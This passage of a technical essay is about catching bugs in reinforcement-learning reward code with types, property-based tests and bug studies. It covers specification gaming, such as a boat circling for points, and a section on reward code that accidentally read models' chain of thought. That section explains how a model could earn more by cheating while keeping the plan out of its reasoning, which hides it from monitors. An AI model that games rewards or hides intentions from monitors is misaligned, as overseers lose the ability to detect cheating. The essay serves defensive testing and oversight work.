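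        action = env.action_space.sample()
        *_, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
        for term in TERMS:
            largest[term] = max(largest[term], abs(info[term]))
        if terminated or truncated:
            env.reset()
    assert min(largest.values()) > 0.001
```

This is the reverse of an ordinary property-based test. The rule would be "the contact cost is always zero", and the programmer hopes to find an input that breaks it. Hypothesis's `find` function can run this search. It returns the simplest input that meets a condition, or raises an error if it can't find one.

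JamesKCS's script was nearly this test, but it ran for ten million steps, far more than it needed. A robot that starts just above the ground touches it almost immediately, so a working contact cost should show up in the first episode.

The names are listed at the top so that a missing term raises an error. If the check had instead looped over whatever terms were in `info`, Ant's version 4 would have passed, because the contact cost was missing by default and so could never be caught at zero. Someone who sets a weight to zero on purpose, as the Farama Foundation suggests for early experiments with a new robot, has to remove that term from the list.

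The test checks the reward terms rather than the raw forces, because some forces are supposed to be zero. In JamesKCS's run with MuJoCo 1.5, where the forces worked, 30 of the 84 values stayed at zero for a million steps. Six belonged to the fixed ground, and the other 24 to the four segments that connect the legs to the torso. A test that required every value to become nonzero at some point would have failed on correct code.

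The threshold of 0.001 matters because a term can be nonzero and still have almost no effect. Humanoid's contact cost has a weight of 0.0000005 and an upper limit of 10. The formula in the documentation applies the limit before the weight, so the cost could never exceed 0.000005 per step, a millionth of the survival bonus. The table of settings on the same page describes the limit as applying to the cost itself, which could then reach 10, twice the survival bonus. A test that only checked for a nonzero value would pass under both readings.

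Random actions don't activate every reward term. AntMaze also had a reward that was always zero, in a mode where the ant receives a new goal each time it reaches the old one. The code chose the new goal before computing the reward, so it measured the ant's distance from the new goal and gave it nothing for reaching the old one. But an ant that moves at random would rarely reach a goal, so its rewards would be almost all zero even in the corrected version. To test this reward, the programmer has to place the ant right next to the goal and let it take the last step.

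## Reward code that read the model's private reasoning

Ant's contact cost was always zero because the contact forces never reached the reward. Reward code can also receive data that it should not. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's newest model at the time.

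The error affected office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reward code included a preference model, also called a reward model. The same error affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets.

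Developers read the chain of thought to check what a model is doing, such as whether it cheated to pass a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring only a model's actions and outputs works far worse than monitoring its reasoning. Grading the reasoning can ruin this evidence. Suppose cheating on a task earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average, and the grader deducts 5 if the reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. A model that mentions its plan and cheats gets 5, which is less than the honest average, but it can still get 10 by cheating without mentioning the plan.

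The exposure was an implementation error, because the company had a rule against it. In a December 2025 addition to the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. A similar, earlier exposure in Claude Opus 4 is less clearly an implementation error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical post from an AI safety organization, attributes it to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such exposure. A check could not have prevented it if there was no settled rule to enforce.

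### Two texts and an ordinary score

Anthropic's update doesn't print the faulty code. The simplest version of such an error would look like this:

```python
def reward(question: str, response: str) -> float:
    return grader(question, response)    # 0 to 10 points

reward(question, answer)                 # intended
reward(question, reasoning + answer)     # accepted, though wrong
```

A static type checker accepts the call whether it passes the reasoning or the answer, because both are text. The score is in points either way, so a unit checker finds no mismatch. Exhaustiveness checking has no missing case to report. The score also stays between 0 and 10, so an assertion about its range passes, and a proof of that range would succeed too.

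Most reward bugs produce a wrong score for some input. Here, each score may be reasonable for the text the grader received, but the grader should not have received the model's private reasoning. Inspecting scores one at a time cannot reveal this mistake.

### A type for the visible answer

Nominal types can keep the two texts apart, as they did for rewards and penalties:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass, field

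@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Reasoning:
    text: str = field(repr=False)

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Answer:
    text: str

def reward(question: str, answer: Answer) -> float: ...

reward(question, reasoning)              # rejected
reward(question, reasoning + answer)     # rejected
reward(question, Answer(reasoning.text + answer.text))

# accepted, though wrong
```

By default, when Python converts a dataclass to text, it includes all the fields. If a programmer inserted a whole episode into the grader's prompt, the reasoning would be included too, and the type checker wouldn't report an error. With `repr=False` set, Python prints an empty `Reasoning()` instead.

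The lighter `NewType` works better here than it did for rewards. Joining two `NewType` strings gives a plain `str`, which the checker rejects where `reward` requires an `Answer`. However, any function that accepts a plain `str` would still accept the reasoning.

Neither version helps if the texts are already mixed when the types are applied. A language model produces a single stream of tokens, with a marker where the reasoning ends, so some function has to cut the stream in two and label the pieces. Python offers two obvious ways to cut, and each fails on a different input:

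| Method | Marker missing because the model ran out of room | Several stretches of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| `partition` (cuts at the first marker) | everything counts as reasoning | later reasoning ends up in the answer |
| `rpartition` (cuts at the last marker) | **unfinished reasoning becomes the answer** | earlier visible text counts as reasoning |

The second column of failures matters for computer tasks, where a model may reason again before every click. In both exposed cases, the program builds an `Answer` that contains reasoning, and all the code after that type-checks. A safer function cuts the text at every marker and returns a sum type with a separate case for unfinished reasoning. Like the function that converts the simulator's speeds, it turns raw data into typed values, so it needs its own tests.

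### Noninterference

Computer security has a stricter version of this idea. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer considered computers that people with different security clearances share. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. For a reward that depends on reasoning c and answer a, the condition is

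reward(c, a) = reward(c′, a)

for every answer a and every two pieces of reasoning c and c′. In other words, changing the hidden input never changes the output.

Information-flow typing checks this condition in the source code. Denning and Denning described such a check for compilers in 1977. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), Volpano, Smith and Irvine turned it into a type system and proved that every program it accepts satisfies noninterference. Each value has a label, which in the simplest system is either secret or public, and there are three main rules:

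- Anything computed from a secret value is secret.
- A secret value can't go where the program requires a public one.
- If a branch depends on a secret condition, the code inside it can't change a public variable.

The last rule catches leaks that don't copy any of the reasoning text. For example, the line `if "cheat" in reasoning.text: score = 0.0` makes the score, and therefore the training, depend on the reasoning without copying it. A programmer could write that line anywhere in the training program that has access to both texts.

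| Mistake | Nominal types | Information-flow types |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the reasoning to `reward` | rejected | rejected |
| Wrapping both texts in one `Answer` | accepted | rejected |
| Setting the score to 0 if the reasoning mentions cheating | accepted | rejected |
| Labeling reasoning as answer when cutting the stream | accepted | accepted |
| The model repeats its reasoning in its answer | accepted | accepted |

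The last row describes model behavior, not a bug in the code. Redwood Research suspects that Claude models don't distinguish strongly between their private reasoning and their answer, and sometimes think in the answer, which graders are supposed to read. One of its researchers guesses that this puts more pressure on the reasoning than the accidental exposure did.

Python's usual type checkers don't track secrecy labels, though Jif, a research extension of Java, does. Strict noninterference would also forbid some rewards that developers want, such as the length penalty in DAPO, which deliberately counts every token the model writes, including its reasoning. Security researchers handle such exceptions with declassification, an explicit operation that releases one fact about a secret. Here it could release only the number of tokens.

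### Changing only the reasoning

Noninterference also makes a good property-based test. Redwood Research proposes taking random episodes, changing the reasoning while leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the reward moves:

```python
@given(episodes, reasonings)
def test_reasoning_never_changes_reward(episode, other):
    changed = replace(episode, reasoning=other)
    assert training_reward(changed) == training_reward(episode)
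```

`training_reward` stands for the whole path from the model's raw output to the final number, so the test also covers the function that splits the stream, which the type checker can't verify. The choice of replacement texts matters because a grader might ignore random letters but react to a plan to fake the result. Useful ones include a confession, a correct solution and a request for full marks.

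Exact equality is too strict if the grader is a language model, because it may score the same text differently each time. Redwood's answer is to look for differences larger than this random variation. Suppose repeated scores for one text have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the tester grades each version n times. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). The tester needs n = 18/d² for a shift of d points to be three times the standard error.

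| Average shift caused by the reasoning | Gradings needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 18 |
| 0.1 points | 1,800 |
| 0.01 points | 180,000 |

OpenAI found a similar fault in its own training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI built an automatic scan for such exposure, which showed that graders had received the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI compared graders that received the reasoning with graders that didn't, and found no easily measured effect. But small shifts are hard to detect this way, because two graders without the reasoning also give different scores if their prompts differ slightly. Redwood Research thinks this might happen 3% of the time, which would hide an effect on 1% of scores.

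An effect that small could still matter if it always pushed in the same direction. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of its reasoning, and a grader that lowers the score only when it does. That would affect 15 episodes in a million. (The review's figure is ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The average score would barely change, but over a very large training run the model might learn to stop mentioning it. Redwood puts the chance that the exposure suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%, and mostly agrees with OpenAI that the damage was small.

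Readers disagreed about whether the exposed reasoning at Anthropic could have affected the reward. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of Redwood's post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one person argued that office and computer tasks are graded on whether the model completed them, so its thoughts were irrelevant. Another replied that a reward model would naturally mark down a stated intent to cheat, even if it was only meant to judge completion. Anthropic mentioned preference models, which supports the reply for at least some episodes. The first commenter is probably right about scripts that only check whether a file exists.

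A tester who only wants to know whether the reasoning reaches the grader can avoid the noise by swapping the grader for a function that records its input. They then put an invented word in the reasoning and search the recording for it. The test finds the exposure even if the real grader would have ignored the reasoning. It could miss a grader that receives a summary of the reasoning, because the summary might leave the word out.

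### Reading 100 samples

Redwood Research also suggests a much less technical check, which is to read exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, so a reader would almost certainly come across the problem. As Redwood points out, the reader has to know that reasoning in the grader's input is a fault, and miscommunication about that may have contributed to the problem.

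Rarer faults are another matter. An earlier error had exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of the episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and 100 samples would miss that more than 99% of the time. Anthropic has since revised its estimates for the larger fault and found more sources of exposure. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the figures from the company's August report:

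| Model | Estimated share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 82% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% from April, possibly because the August estimates count only exposed episodes that Anthropic later trained on. thezvi still considers the news worse than before, because the figures are lower bounds and Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost every source of exposure. By thezvi's account, Anthropic now also believes that the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

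Redwood's main criticism is that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the first error in Opus 4.6 so that reasoning couldn't reach the reward code again. It estimates that noticing the larger fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken someone a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training would have taken a couple of weeks. The first estimate now looks optimistic for Opus 4.6. If 0.2% of episodes were exposed, a reader would have needed about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

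Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that the incidents happened because many teams were building training tasks in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. Redwood also praises Anthropic's openness and doesn't treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work, because Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on reading the chain of thought.

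If Redwood's guess is right, the fault lies in the code of a particular task, and sampling episodes is an inefficient way to find it. A task that supplies 0.01% of the episodes will rarely appear in a sample of 100. Running the test with the invented word once on every task would be certain to reach it. That would also work before the first training run, when, as Redwood notes, there may be no representative sample of episodes to read. Webull reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to bring the exposed share below 0.1%. At that level, a sample of 100 episodes would include no exposed ones at least 90% of the time.

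## A boat race won by going in circles

Anthropic's reward code broke the company's own rule, but the best-known case of a reward gone wrong involved no such mistake. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward. It had included CoastRunners in an internal set of racing games for measuring learning algorithms, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race.

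The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

### The four checks on the game's score

OpenAI's post doesn't print the reward code, but passing a game's score to a learner takes little more than this:

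```python
def reward(score_before: int, score_now: int) -> int:
    return score_now - score_before
```

Static type checking accepts the function because both scores are whole numbers and so is their difference. Nominal types for scores and rewards would only make the programmer write `Reward(score_now - score_before)`, and OpenAI did intend to use the change in score as the reward.

Unit checking finds no error either. A strict programmer could declare game points and reward points as different units, and the compiler would then require a conversion factor, such as 1 reward point per game point. The mistaken assumption is in that factor, but the compiler checks only its unit.

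The function has no cases for exhaustiveness checking to examine. If the programmer had rewritten the scoring as a `match` over the game's events, the checker would have required a branch for crossing the finish line. A branch with `return 0` would have passed the check, though having to write it might have made someone stop and think.

A tester could check that the rewards in an episode add up to the final score, and that hitting a target never lowers the reward. Both rules hold while the boat circles in the lagoon. All four checks pass because the code computed what its authors meant it to, and the error was in the specification.

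### Five ways to be wrong with correct code

The game's score was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the real goal. Proxies are common in rewards for self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and found that 13 rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive, such as staying near the center of the lane. In one of the 13, which used a racing game, the researchers noticed that their cars didn't take the best line around the track because they always tried to stay in the middle of it.

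A reward can also lack a term. If a self-driving car's reward function counts progress toward the destination but omits passenger comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently. Type, unit and exhaustiveness checks miss this omission because they cover only the terms in the code, which may all be correct.

Wrong weights are harder to see, because a crash penalty of 50 points has the same type and unit as one of 5 million. Knox and colleagues estimated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score higher than driving under each of nine published rewards. Even under the most cautious reward, driving still scored higher at a crash rate 2,000 times their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

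Sometimes the formula is fine and the number that goes into it is the wrong one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting the block raises that face, but so does turning the block upside down, and the arm learned to flip it. Any height in metres would have passed a unit check. (Unlike Reacher's distance from before the move, this was no implementation error, because the designers chose the bottom face on purpose.)

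The fault can also lie in the simulator. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A reward for moving forward was correct for the motion the simulator computed, so no test of the reward formula will expose the bug, though testing the physics might. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to wrong assumptions about the simulated physics, which designers rarely state and may never have thought about.

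These categories overlap. The height of the bottom face is also a proxy, and one could describe the boat race failure as a missing reward term for finishing. The distinction still matters for repairs, because fixing a wrong weight means changing a number, but a wrong proxy may require a new reward.

### A reward with nothing to read

All of these rewards are formulas that a person can read. The neural network in a reward model has a type, from text to number, but its millions or billions of numerical parameters have no names, units or cases. A static checker can verify that the program passes the right kind of text to the network and uses the result correctly, but it can't determine which texts score well.

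OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how a change in a model's word use can go unnoticed. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation of the complaints. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but use of these words rose again with GPT-5.4.

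ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

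OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI says this happened because the model's own outputs, including those with goblins, went into later training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins.

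OpenAI doesn't say whether a trained network or a language model with written instructions computed the Nerdy reward. Either way, the result is hard to classify as an implementation error or a specification error. The developers wanted to reward playful language, and no line of code was wrong, but the score also favored goblins.

A property-based test could have caught it: replacing "goblin" with another noun should not change the score much. But nobody would write that test before hearing about the goblins. More general rules are possible. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, wrote down how a good reward model should rank four answers to a factual question:

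correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

They produced the hedged versions by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five reward models they tested preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged one, and accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. This is a form of property-based testing that requires no knowledge of how the network works.

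Fixing a problem that such a test finds can cause a new one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended questions correctly. Its results on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Confidence and accuracy stayed level when they trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

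They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true reward for each text. Training changes what the model writes, so the network may work well on every text in the test set but badly on the texts the trained policy will produce. The same limit applies to a Hypothesis strategy written before training.

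Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing on texts that the reward itself selects and measuring several features, such as length, confidence and flattery. One way to do this without a training run is best-of-N sampling, in which an existing model writes N answers and the tester keeps the one with the highest reward. A tester who compared the vocabulary of the kept answers with that of the rest might have found the goblins without already suspecting them, if the reward's preference for them was strong enough to show.

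Other tools are meant to describe a reward model's preferences in words. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored, generated possible explanations for the scores and tested them on altered answers. This left six suspicious preferences, including ones for padding and prestigious-sounding language. In another project, OpenAI trained a model to write grading instructions that lead a second language model to the same choices as a reward model. A person can read those instructions, but they describe the reward model's choices and are not the computation that produces them. The instructions could omit a preference that rarely changes which answer wins.

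### Whether passing the checks makes people careless

The four checks may do harm if they make people trust a reward that passes them all and still sends a boat in circles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* gives a good example of a misleading pass. It tested jsonschema, a library that checks the structure of data, on 80 faulty requests of the kind that AI agents send to other programs. The library accepted none of them, for a false-positive rate of zero, but it had been unable to parse any of them and so never checked their content. The paper therefore recommends reporting how many inputs a checker could process alongside its error rate. It also warns that the zero error rates of its own stricter checkers apply only to the cases it generated. Ant's contact cost, which was always zero, would have looked just as correct in most tests.

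The usual reply is that routine checks free people to think about intent. A reviewer who has to search for flipped signs, wrong units and missing branches may have little attention left to consider whether hitting targets is related to winning the race.

Two small studies bear on this reply, though neither tests it directly. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with a person's judgment. The person looks at pairs of episodes and says which is better. If the reward gives the better episode a higher return in P pairs and a lower one in Q pairs, with no ties, the coefficient is

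(P − Q) / (P + Q)

With 12 agreements and 3 disagreements it is 0.6. In their study, access to the coefficient helped 11 practitioners choose between finished reward functions.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns for 15 pairs of episodes and which episode in each pair an expert preferred. Six of them also saw the coefficient after every change. Policies trained on these six practitioners' rewards touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. These six also reported a workload about 30% lower.

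The groups had only five and six people, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. But the coefficient only summarized information that both groups already had, so the result suggests that people judge intent better when a program does the bookkeeping. Type checkers do a different kind of bookkeeping, and neither study tested whether people stop looking for problems once they see a good result. The coefficient could also mislead people, because if every clip of the boat race showed a boat that finished, a reward could score a perfect 1 and still favor circling in the lagoon.

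The argument that these checks create false confidence seems to be a good reason to state what each one covered, but not to skip them. Without the checks, a reviewer still has the same questions about intent and also has to look for a flipped sign.

### Finishing beats not finishing

A more ambitious defense of the checks is that specification errors are only unwritten properties. Once someone writes the intent down, a program can test it. For the boat race, the obvious rule is that finishing beats not finishing:

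```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

events = st.lists(st.sampled_from(["target", "crash"]), max_size=50)

@given(events, events)
def test_finishing_beats_not_finishing(a, b):
    assert episode_return(a + ["finish"]) > episode_return(b)
```

Suppose each target gives 10 points, finishing gives nothing, and there is no discounting. The test fails, and Hypothesis should shrink the failure to two empty lists. The flaw in the reward is that a boat that goes straight to the finish line gets 0, the same as a boat that does nothing. The test finds this without any training and without anyone having thought of the lagoon.

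If the programmer adds a bonus of 100 for finishing, the test fails again, this time on a boat that hits ten targets and never finishes. A bonus of 501 passes, but only because the generated lists stop at 50 events, while the targets in the lagoon keep coming back. The programmer needs a real limit on the points a boat can collect. If a race lasts at most 300 seconds and a boat can hit at most one target per second, that limit is 3,000 points, so a bonus of 3,001 satisfies the rule for every possible race.

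A policy that maximizes this new reward circles in the lagoon for as long as it can, then crosses the finish line just before time runs out, which fully satisfies the rule. The players' goal was to finish quickly, so the programmer needs another rule, that an earlier finish beats a later one. To satisfy both rules, the programmer has to make the target points almost worthless, which replaces the game's score with a reward for finishing time.

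(Discounting changes the numbers. At γ = 0.99 per second, each second of delay costs 1% of the bonus, or about 30 points, so the boat would head for the finish. But a finish in the last second would count for only about 5% of its value, and the original rule would need a bonus of about 19,200.)

A reward for solving math problems has a proved ordering of this kind. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, give a language model partial credit for code that runs and passes tests, even if its final answer is wrong. To keep partial credit from outweighing the answer, they cut most of it to a quarter when the answer is wrong:

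| Part of the reward | Most a wrong answer can earn | Least a correct answer can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Code that runs and passes tests | 0.25 × 1.80 = 0.45 | 0 |
| Program's output matches the stated answer | 0.75 | 0 |
| Correct final answer | 0 | 1.50 |
| Total | **1.45** | **1.60** |

Any correct answer in a valid format therefore beats any wrong one. Without the cut, a wrong answer could earn 2.80. Liu and Xie point out that the guarantee covers only the total reward. Their learning algorithm also rescales separate scores for parts of each solution, which may not preserve the ordering.

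The guarantee depends on knowing the right answer to every problem in advance. The boat-race rule also needs a reliable signal that the boat has finished. A game can probably supply one, but for many tasks recognizing success is the hard part. For the Lego blocks, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

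Someone also has to think of the rule, but even very simple rules can be very useful. Knox and colleagues checked whether published driving rewards ranked a car that stays parked above one that drives halfway and crashes. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate ranked the crash higher, which took only arithmetic to find. For subtler loopholes, they suggest watching a trained policy for bad behavior and comparing the episode's return with what it would have been without that behavior. This produces a useful rule for the next training run, but the rule comes too late for the current one.

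Ranking episodes correctly isn't enough either, because the same policy can produce different outcomes from one episode to the next. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. This ranks the outcomes correctly, but a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

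A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows how general this problem is. Two rewards are "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. When all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. A programmer can therefore make a reward safe for a list of behaviors, but training can produce behaviors that aren't on the list.

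## What studies of real bugs say about how much the checks catch

The bugs described so far are ones that somebody noticed, understood and wrote up, so they can't show how often each kind occurs. Software researchers estimate this by collecting hundreds of bugs from public forums and code repositories. Two groups have done this for reinforcement learning, and others have measured how many bugs type checkers and property-based tests catch in ordinary software. Nobody seems to have measured how many they catch in reward code.

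### Two collections of reinforcement-learning faults

Nikanjam and colleagues identified 27 faults of 11 types from 329 Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer and 432 closed GitHub issues from four reinforcement-learning libraries. The types include never trying random actions and updating the wrong network, but none concerns the reward formula. The closest is failing to detect the end of an episode, which 58% of the 19 practitioners in their survey had come across.

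Reward bugs are absent partly because of how the researchers chose which faults to include. They discarded common programming errors because they wanted faults peculiar to reinforcement learning. One survey participant suggested adding "Wrong data type when storing the environment state somewhere", which is the kind of error a type checker is meant to catch, but the researchers counted it as a generic coding problem. Three other participants raised the definition of the problem, including the reward function, and the researchers judged this not directly related to faults in programs. Excluding common programming errors would probably have ruled out OpenAI's flipped sign, and excluding problem definition would probably have ruled out the boat that went in circles.

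Thomas and colleagues extended this taxonomy with a search of 2,787 posts, and they did include the reward. Just under a third of their faults, 35 in all, belong to a reward category, and six more concern the flags that mark the end of an episode:

| Fault | Cases | Check that could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Termination or time-limit flag set wrongly | 5 | property-based test; a sum type makes the choice explicit |
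| Shaping potential not zero at the end | 2 | property-based test, or a separate type for terminal states |
| No check for the end of an episode | 1 | exhaustiveness, with a sum type |
| Reward undefined for some behavior | 1 | exhaustiveness, if the behaviors form a list |
| Reward adjusted after the observations were rescaled | 1 | nominal types for raw and rescaled observations |
| Poorly chosen reward function | 15 | none, though comparing scripted policies may help |
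| Missing reward scaling | 7 | none, unless someone has stated a range |
| Poorly chosen discount factor | 7 | none |
| Reward given too rarely | 1 | none |
| Unnecessary reward scaling | 1 | none |

The last column is a judgment based on short descriptions of the faults, since nobody has run the checks on them. By this count, well-designed types or tests could have caught 10 of the 41. Most of the other 31 are tuning problems, where the code probably did what its author meant. Plain annotations that only declare a value to be a number would have caught none of the 41, and no category involves units.

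Flipped signs and mixed-up units may still be common, because Thomas and colleagues left out generic coding errors too. Programmers are also more likely to post on forums about bugs with visible symptoms. Nikanjam and colleagues list the symptoms that programmers saw in 11 real faulty programs: poor performance in seven, unstable learning in two and an error message in two. A flipped sign in the reward rarely gives the programmer such a reason to ask for help.

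The individual counts are also uncertain. Before discussing their labels, Thomas and colleagues' raters had an agreement score of 0.546, where 1 is perfect and a common rule is to reject data below 0.667. Discussion raised the score to 0.926.

### A checker with no place for the reward formula

Nikanjam and colleagues also built DRLinter, a static checker for reinforcement-learning programs. It turns the source code into a graph, with nodes for parts such as the simulated environment, the neural network and the random exploration. It then applies a rule for each type of fault. For example, DRLinter reports a fault if the graph shows that the program starts the environment but never moves it forward. A check takes about 1.7 seconds.

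DRLinter had a reported recall of 75%, meaning it found three quarters of the known faults, and a reported precision of 100%, meaning everything it flagged was an actual fault. The paper's abstract gives these figures for 21 faulty programs, but they apply only to the six real ones. The other 15 were copies of a working program in which the researchers had planted faults, and DRLinter found all of those faults.

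Six programs is a small sample, and these six had also served as models for the planted faults, so the trial shows that the rules work on faults the rules' authors already knew. Since every program in the trial was faulty, the perfect precision is weak evidence about false alarms on correct code.

DRLinter's graph records that each step returns a reward but not how the reward is calculated, so DRLinter would miss a flipped sign. Its approach could still be useful for checking code that uses rewards. A rule could look for programs that merge Gymnasium's `terminated` and `truncated` flags into `done` and then multiply by `(1 - done)` in the learning target. An ordinary type checker accepts this pattern, but it is easy to recognize in source code.

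### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by making a small change to a program, called a mutation, and checking whether any test fails. *Would your tests catch a real bug in a reinforcement-learning agent?* (2025), a post from Thomas and colleagues' lab, points out that this is informative only if the mutations resemble real faults. The team therefore derived 15 kinds of mutation from the faults in its taxonomy.

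Three of the 15 mutations affect the reward, by changing the discount factor, changing the reward's scale or making rewards rarer. The team's tool includes only the discount factor mutation. It leaves out mutations that need custom code for each task, and making rewards rarer requires knowing how the task computes them.

*Teralizer* (2025) cites studies of ordinary software in which the share of mutations that tests detect correlates with their ability to detect real faults. Mutation testing assumes that real faults are small departures from a correct program, and that tests good enough to catch simple faults also catch more complex ones. The first assumption holds for a flipped sign in reward code, but not for a reward that leaves out finishing the race.

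For a short formula, an engineer can find gaps in the tests by writing faulty versions by hand and checking whether the tests catch them. The two monotonicity tests for the GPT-2 reward detect either sign flip in r − β × log ratio. But both tests pass on r − 2β × log ratio, where the penalty is twice too large, and on r − β, where the log ratio is missing, because a larger log ratio doesn't raise the total in either version. One test with a known answer catches both faults. With a rating of 2, a log ratio of 5 and β = 0.1, the correct total is 1.5, while the faulty versions give 1.0 and 1.9.

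### Fifteen percent of public bugs

The best-known estimate for type checkers comes from Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*. They randomly sampled 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they restored the code from just before the fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines and ran the Flow and TypeScript checkers. They counted a reported error only if the annotations were also correct for the fixed program. Otherwise they could have "detected" any bug by declaring a number to be a boolean.

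Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%). They mostly caught the same bugs, so together they caught only 63.

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects*, repeated the experiment with mypy. It caught 43 of 400 defects, or 11%. However, 181 of the 400 reports turned out to describe improvements or adaptations to outside changes instead of mistakes. Of the 219 actual mistakes, mypy caught 33, which is again 15%. (About a quarter of the 400 came from a single project, the server-management tool Ansible, so the sample is less varied than it sounds.)

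The bugs that the checkers missed look a lot like reward bugs. Gao and colleagues classified 78% of the bugs that both checkers missed as errors in implementing the specification. Khan and colleagues found that mypy regularly missed defects whose fix was to change a value, because static analysis ignores values. A wrong weight or conversion factor in a reward is such a defect.

The bugs that mypy caught are less typical of rewards. The largest group, 14 of the 43, came from code that didn't allow for `None`, Python's placeholder for a missing value. Another seven confused text with raw bytes, a mistake that was easier to make in Python 2. A reward formula for a robot is mostly arithmetic on numbers that are always present. (A program that grades a language model's answers handles more text and more missing values, so the general figures may fit it better.)

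### Why both studies counted public bugs

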